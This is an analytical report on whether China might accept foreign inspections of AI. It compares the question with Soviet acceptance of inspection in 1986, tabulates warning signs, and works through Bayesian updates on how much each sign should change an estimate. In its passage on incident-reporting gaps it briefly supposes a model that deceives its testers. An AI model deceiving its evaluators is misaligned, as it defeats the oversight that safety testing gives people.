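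These statements are evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, or at least want to seem to. They are weaker evidence that China would accept checks, since they are easy to make and commit it to nothing. McGuire's argument is about what each side would gain or lose from an agreement, so it could be right even if the officials are sincere. Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI and still think it more dangerous to let Americans see how far behind China is.

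The Asia Society expects at least one or two years of work, leading to several narrow arrangements between technical experts and political officials rather than a single arms-control treaty. It thinks misuse of AI for nuclear or biological weapons may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither government wants these abilities to spread to other countries or groups. Hacking would be harder, since each accuses the other of it. Like Xiao Qian, the Asia Society sees the split between technical expertise and political authority as an obstacle that would remain even if Trump and Xi both wanted an agreement.

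The next talks could bring inspections closer without mentioning them. In Caixin in November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If they agreed on required safety tests, each would have a reason to ask whether the other's companies had done them. They might take each other's word at first, but they would have a written commitment that could be checked, which the talks have not yet produced.

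## What signs would show that China was moving toward inspections?

The best signs would be steps that Beijing could not easily reverse, such as letting foreign engineers into a data centre or writing exceptions into its secrecy laws. Speeches are weak evidence, even Xi Jinping's. By late 2026 China's leaders had warned about AI risks and agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but had taken none of the steps that would be hard to reverse. The Soviet case shows which signs to watch for and how little warning they may give.

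### How much notice did the Soviet signs give?

Moscow publicly accepted inspection on 19 August 1986. The table shows how long before that date each earlier sign appeared.

| Date | Sign | Notice | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Shevardnadze replaces Gromyko as foreign minister | 13 months | The appointment, but not what it meant for inspection |
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev promises on-site inspection in his plan to abolish nuclear weapons | 7 months | The whole plan, which Washington distrusted |
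| 28 May 1986 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences agrees to admit American seismologists | 12 weeks | The agreement, but not who had approved it |
| 26 June 1986 | Gorbachev sides with Grinevsky against Marshal Akhromeyev | Nearly 8 weeks | Only hints from Soviet diplomats |
| 9 July 1986 | The seismologists set up their first station | 6 weeks | Americans working near a Soviet test site |

The January declaration was early and public, but few Western officials believed it. Kosaka quotes Reagan telling his advisers on 3 February that Washington should make the Soviets show that they were not serious about reductions. Reagan had good reason to doubt the plan, since its drafters had expected a refusal, but Gorbachev meant it. Savranskaya and Blanton add that the plan also reflected a real shift in Soviet military thinking. Declarations are hard to judge because a sincere leader and a propagandist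 would both make them.

The seismologists' arrival was better evidence. The Soviet military had opposed the project, so American instruments on Soviet soil showed that somebody had overruled the military.

The most direct sign was that Soviet diplomats began to hint, after the June Politburo meeting, that they could accept inspectors. Western governments made little of it. In July Britain and West Germany offered Moscow a compromise that left out on-site inspection. Some NATO governments also thought Moscow would need a permanent consultative body before it could accept inspection, since its diplomats had insisted on one. Robert Barry, the chief American negotiator, later testified that Moscow had accepted inspection without one, according to the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe's *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*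 (1986), a congressional hearing record.

Even the late signs were hard to read. When Moscow called Grinevsky and his military adviser home eleven days before the deadline, Western diplomats correctly expected them to return with permission for the last concessions. Warsaw Pact delegates thought Moscow had gone as far as it could, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Barry was still cautious after winning the argument. He told Congress on 1 October that people should distinguish what Moscow said about openness from what it was ready to deliver. Soviet negotiators had refused even to name the divisions taking part in exercises, which Western governments had done since 1975. He also doubted that the new openness would extend to human rights, but Gorbachev let Andrei Sakharov return from exile before the end of the year.

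Outsiders had to wait still longer to see whether Moscow would keep its promise. American officers carried out the first inspection under the Stockholm rules in August 1987, at a military exercise near Minsk.

### Seven signs to watch for in China

The table lists the steps roughly from easiest to hardest for Beijing. The column on who would have to agree is partly a judgment, because Beijing has never had to make most of these decisions for AI.

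| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Who would have to agree | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official texts that use the words for on-site verification | Texts on AI call for monitoring, not foreign inspection | The foreign ministry and the party leadership | Officials may expect Washington to refuse |
| A named agency to receive inspectors | None for AI | The State Council and the ministries that share responsibility for AI | The agency might only answer a hotline |
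| Domestic rules that make AI companies report incidents and admit state inspectors | Partly in place for public services; large gaps for in-house research | The internet regulator and the industry and police ministries | Beijing wants these powers for its own purposes |
| Joint tests with foreign institutes | None known with the US government; an exchange of methods is planned | The foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the laboratories and state security | Testers may see only models that anyone can download |
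| Exemptions from secrecy law | None announced for AI | State security and, for a change in the law, the legislature | Officials may move secret work elsewhere first |
| A trial visit to a data centre | None known | The operator, local government and state security, plus the military if it uses the site | The host may choose a showpiece |
| A compulsory right of inspection | None | Xi and the Politburo Standing Committee, with Washington accepting the same duty | The two governments may not ratify it, or may exempt the sites that matter |

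One easily checked sign would be a change in the wording of official texts. The Chinese versions of the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties use *hecha* for verification and *shicha* for inspection. When Xi and the Politburo talk about AI, they use *jiance*, which means monitoring. Xinhua's official list of results from the September summit mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces, but not verification. A proposal that used *hecha* for AI would be new, though it would still matter who did the checking.

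Naming an agency would be a stronger sign, because Beijing would have to settle which ministry was in charge. The Asia Society lists at least seven bodies with a stake in frontier AI, including the armed forces, the Ministry of State Security and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. None of them both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority over the others. The foreign ministry conducts the diplomacy, but it has neither the technical staff nor the rank to direct the rest.

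China has a model to copy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which helps regulate the AI industry, also includes the office that deals with foreign inspectors at chemical plants. A purely bilateral deal would probably require China to receive American inspectors, which would be harder than receiving an international agency's staff.

The incident channel might produce an agency that could be mistaken for an inspection office. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in an existing safety institution. Those staff could explain accidents for years without letting a foreigner into a laboratory.

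Beijing's choice of delegates may also be a sign. The Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi, the scientist who runs Beijing's safety institute, because his presence would suggest that China wanted a technical discussion. It expects Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, to matter more than the diplomats, since he helps oversee both the internet regulator and the security apparatus. Cai sat beside Xi at the Shenzhen talks, according to 聯合新聞網's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, but he accompanies Xi to most such meetings, so his attendance is weak evidence about China's position on AI.

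### Can Beijing inspect its own AI companies?

China has made the most progress on domestic supervision. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, regulators can inspect companies that offer generative AI services to the public. The companies must explain where their training data came from and how their algorithms work, and must give inspectors technical help. The Asia Society describes the CAC's registration system, which requires security assessments, as the main way for a generative AI service to get clearance. Lee and Hedlin report in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the CAC has recently demanded safety tests, ways to trace models, and safeguards against loss of control.

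The 2023 rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. Foreign inspectors would care most about these models, because a company would probably not release a model from a forbidden training run.

Incident reporting has a similar gap. Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure within one hour. A hospital would have to tell the authorities if an AI agent broke into its computers, but the rules would probably not apply if a model deceived its testers without damaging any network. Lee and Hedlin conclude that leading AI companies in both countries do not currently provide the information the incident channel would need.

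New rules for supervising AI companies are weak evidence that China is moving toward foreign inspections. The party would want to know what its AI companies were doing even if it planned never to tell another government. But it could not give foreign inspectors reliable figures without such rules, so they make a turn more feasible, though not much more likely.

A rule would be better evidence if it required every training run above a set size to be declared before it began, as in the scheme Daley proposed. It would also be better evidence if it required records in a format that both governments had agreed on and guaranteed that handing them over would not count as leaking secrets, since Beijing would have little domestic reason to offer that guarantee.

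### Joint tests, trial visits and secrecy exemptions

The planned exchange of testing methods would be a modest start. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve such discussions. A joint test would go further, particularly if foreign testers examined an unreleased Chinese model. The Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers already argue that properly assessing a system requires access to it, which people in Washington can easily take as pressure to share American technology. That argument would be much harder to dismiss if Beijing offered access to its own models in return.

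A trial visit to a data centre would be stronger evidence than a test, but it might not lead quickly to regular inspections. In 2016 China let American regulators inspect one audit firm as a trial, then took six years to grant them full access. A visit would be more convincing if the Americans chose the site, if the site served government customers, or if a second visit followed without a new negotiation.

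Exemptions from China's secrecy rules could give more warning than any Soviet sign did. China's legislature usually publishes draft laws for comment and reviews them more than once, which can take many months. A draft protecting engineers who spoke to inspectors would therefore be public well before any inspectors arrived. But the leadership could instead grant exemptions in an internal document, and outsiders might learn of them only when the inspectors did.

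A compulsory inspection right would settle most doubts about Beijing's intentions, but only if both governments were willing to use it. Governments rarely accuse a country that a great power protects (Uppsala University, 2026), and they might hesitate even more to accuse China itself. Outsiders would learn little about whether China would honour a treaty right that nobody had used for ten years.

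### How much should one sign change an estimate?

A sign is useful to the extent that it is more common when China is moving toward inspections than when it is not. The numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts.

Suppose an observer initially puts the chance that China is moving toward a turn at 5%. In 1,000 imaginary cases, a turn would be under way in 50. Suppose also that a trial visit to a site the Americans chose would occur in half of the cases with a turn but only a tenth of those without. The visit would then occur in 25 of the 50 cases with a turn and 95 of the 950 without. An observer who saw such a visit should therefore raise the estimate to 25 out of 120, or about 21%.

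A speech by Xi about the dangers of AI is much weaker evidence. Suppose he would give one in 90% of the cases with a turn and 75% of the cases without. The speech is then only 1.2 times as likely with a turn as without. He would give it in 45 cases with a turn and about 712 without, so the estimate rises to about 6%.

The same calculation, using odds, is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5 gives 5 to 19, which is 5 out of 24, or about 21%.

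MIRI finds Chinese signals of willingness to work on AI governance going back to at least 2017. China has not accepted foreign inspection of its AI since then, which is a reason to keep the likelihood ratio for such statements close to one. Ten speeches, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the estimate from 5% to about 25% if they were independent evidence. But officials often repeat the same approved phrases, so the tenth speech may add almost no new evidence.

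Strong signs can overlap too. A trial visit would probably need an exemption from the secrecy laws, so an observer who already knew about the visit should not count the exemption as separate evidence.

The absence of a sign that would normally accompany a turn is also evidence against one. In the example, Xi would give no speech in 5 of the cases with a turn and about 238 of those without. If he stopped warning about AI, the estimate would therefore fall from 5% to about 2%, a larger change than another speech would produce.

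### What would show movement away?

New secrecy rules covering chip counts, training records or safety tests would suggest that China was moving away from inspections. Beijing could, for example, classify the size of large training runs as core data. An order to stop publishing model weights would also be a bad sign, because it would give the security services more secrets to guard.

Some secrecy rules could be signs of a move toward inspections, as the revised rules on audit files were. A rule that listed a few secret sites might be a step toward inspecting the others, but one that used broad phrases such as "national security and interests" would not be.

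Suspending the AI dialogue, as China suspended nuclear talks in 2024, would be a clearer setback. So far the dialogue has survived the dispute over rented chips. At Shenzhen, both sides still promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. This is mildly encouraging, though Beijing may have cared more about keeping Trump friendly than about talking about AI.

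Personnel changes could also matter. If Zeng Yi or Xue Lan lost their advisory posts, or if Chinese scientists stopped meeting with foreign colleagues, Xi would have fewer people to tell him how inspections might work. A single cancelled meeting would be weak evidence of such a change.

### What would make a Chinese offer worthwhile?

A Chinese official who wanted to propose inspections would first look for evidence that Washington would accept them and reciprocate, so signs of American willingness are also evidence of whether China is moving toward inspections.

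There are few such signs yet. Trump told NBC that he and Xi agreed on at least minimal limits for AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Chan thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future."

American domestic rules are also limited. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. The government's main AI testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, while Britain's has almost $90 million. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September does not require them to report to regulators.

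Four American steps would make a Chinese offer more worthwhile:

- Washington proposes a specific limit on frontier AI and asks for inspections to enforce it.
- Congress gives the government the power to admit Chinese inspectors to American laboratories.
- Washington promises not to use inspection records to enforce export controls.
- Any relief from chip controls comes in a form that the next president could not easily reverse.

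The fourth matters because Trump has about two years left in office. Chinese leaders would have good reason to doubt a promise that depended on his friendship with Xi.

Beijing might learn of a change in Washington's position from a leak before any formal offer. On 17 September 1986, during the last days of the Stockholm talks, the New York Times reported that the United States was ready to accept inspection flights in Soviet aircraft. Barry testified that the leak had an immediate effect on the Soviet side and damaged the American position. A similar leak could lead China to make an offer or to wait for a better one.

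### A change of principle or a limited bargain?

China could accept some inspections without a Gorbachev-style turn. In a limited bargain like the audit agreement, it would probably admit inspectors to a short list of sites in return for a specific benefit, and the party might say almost nothing about it in public.

A change of principle would count as a turn, and Xi or his successor would have to make it over the objections of the security services. Party newspapers would then have to explain the change to officials, who have heard for years that foreigners asking about data may be spies.

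Even a compulsory agreement may not tell them apart. Observers disagreed about how much Moscow had conceded at Stockholm. It became much clearer in April 1987, when Gorbachev offered even broader inspections of missile sites.

The equivalent for China would be a second agreement in a different field, without a new threat to force it. The checks on buyers of controlled US goods, which came after the audit agreement, don't qualify because they followed a separate American threat.

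Nuclear weapons would be the hardest field for China to open to inspection. According to 聯合新聞網, Trump said after Shenzhen that Xi agreed with his idea of limiting nuclear arsenals, though Trump admitted that a deal would be difficult. If Beijing let foreigners count its warheads and stopped insisting that the larger nuclear powers disarm first, it would be giving up the secrecy it has defended longest, and an offer to open its data centres would be much easier to believe.
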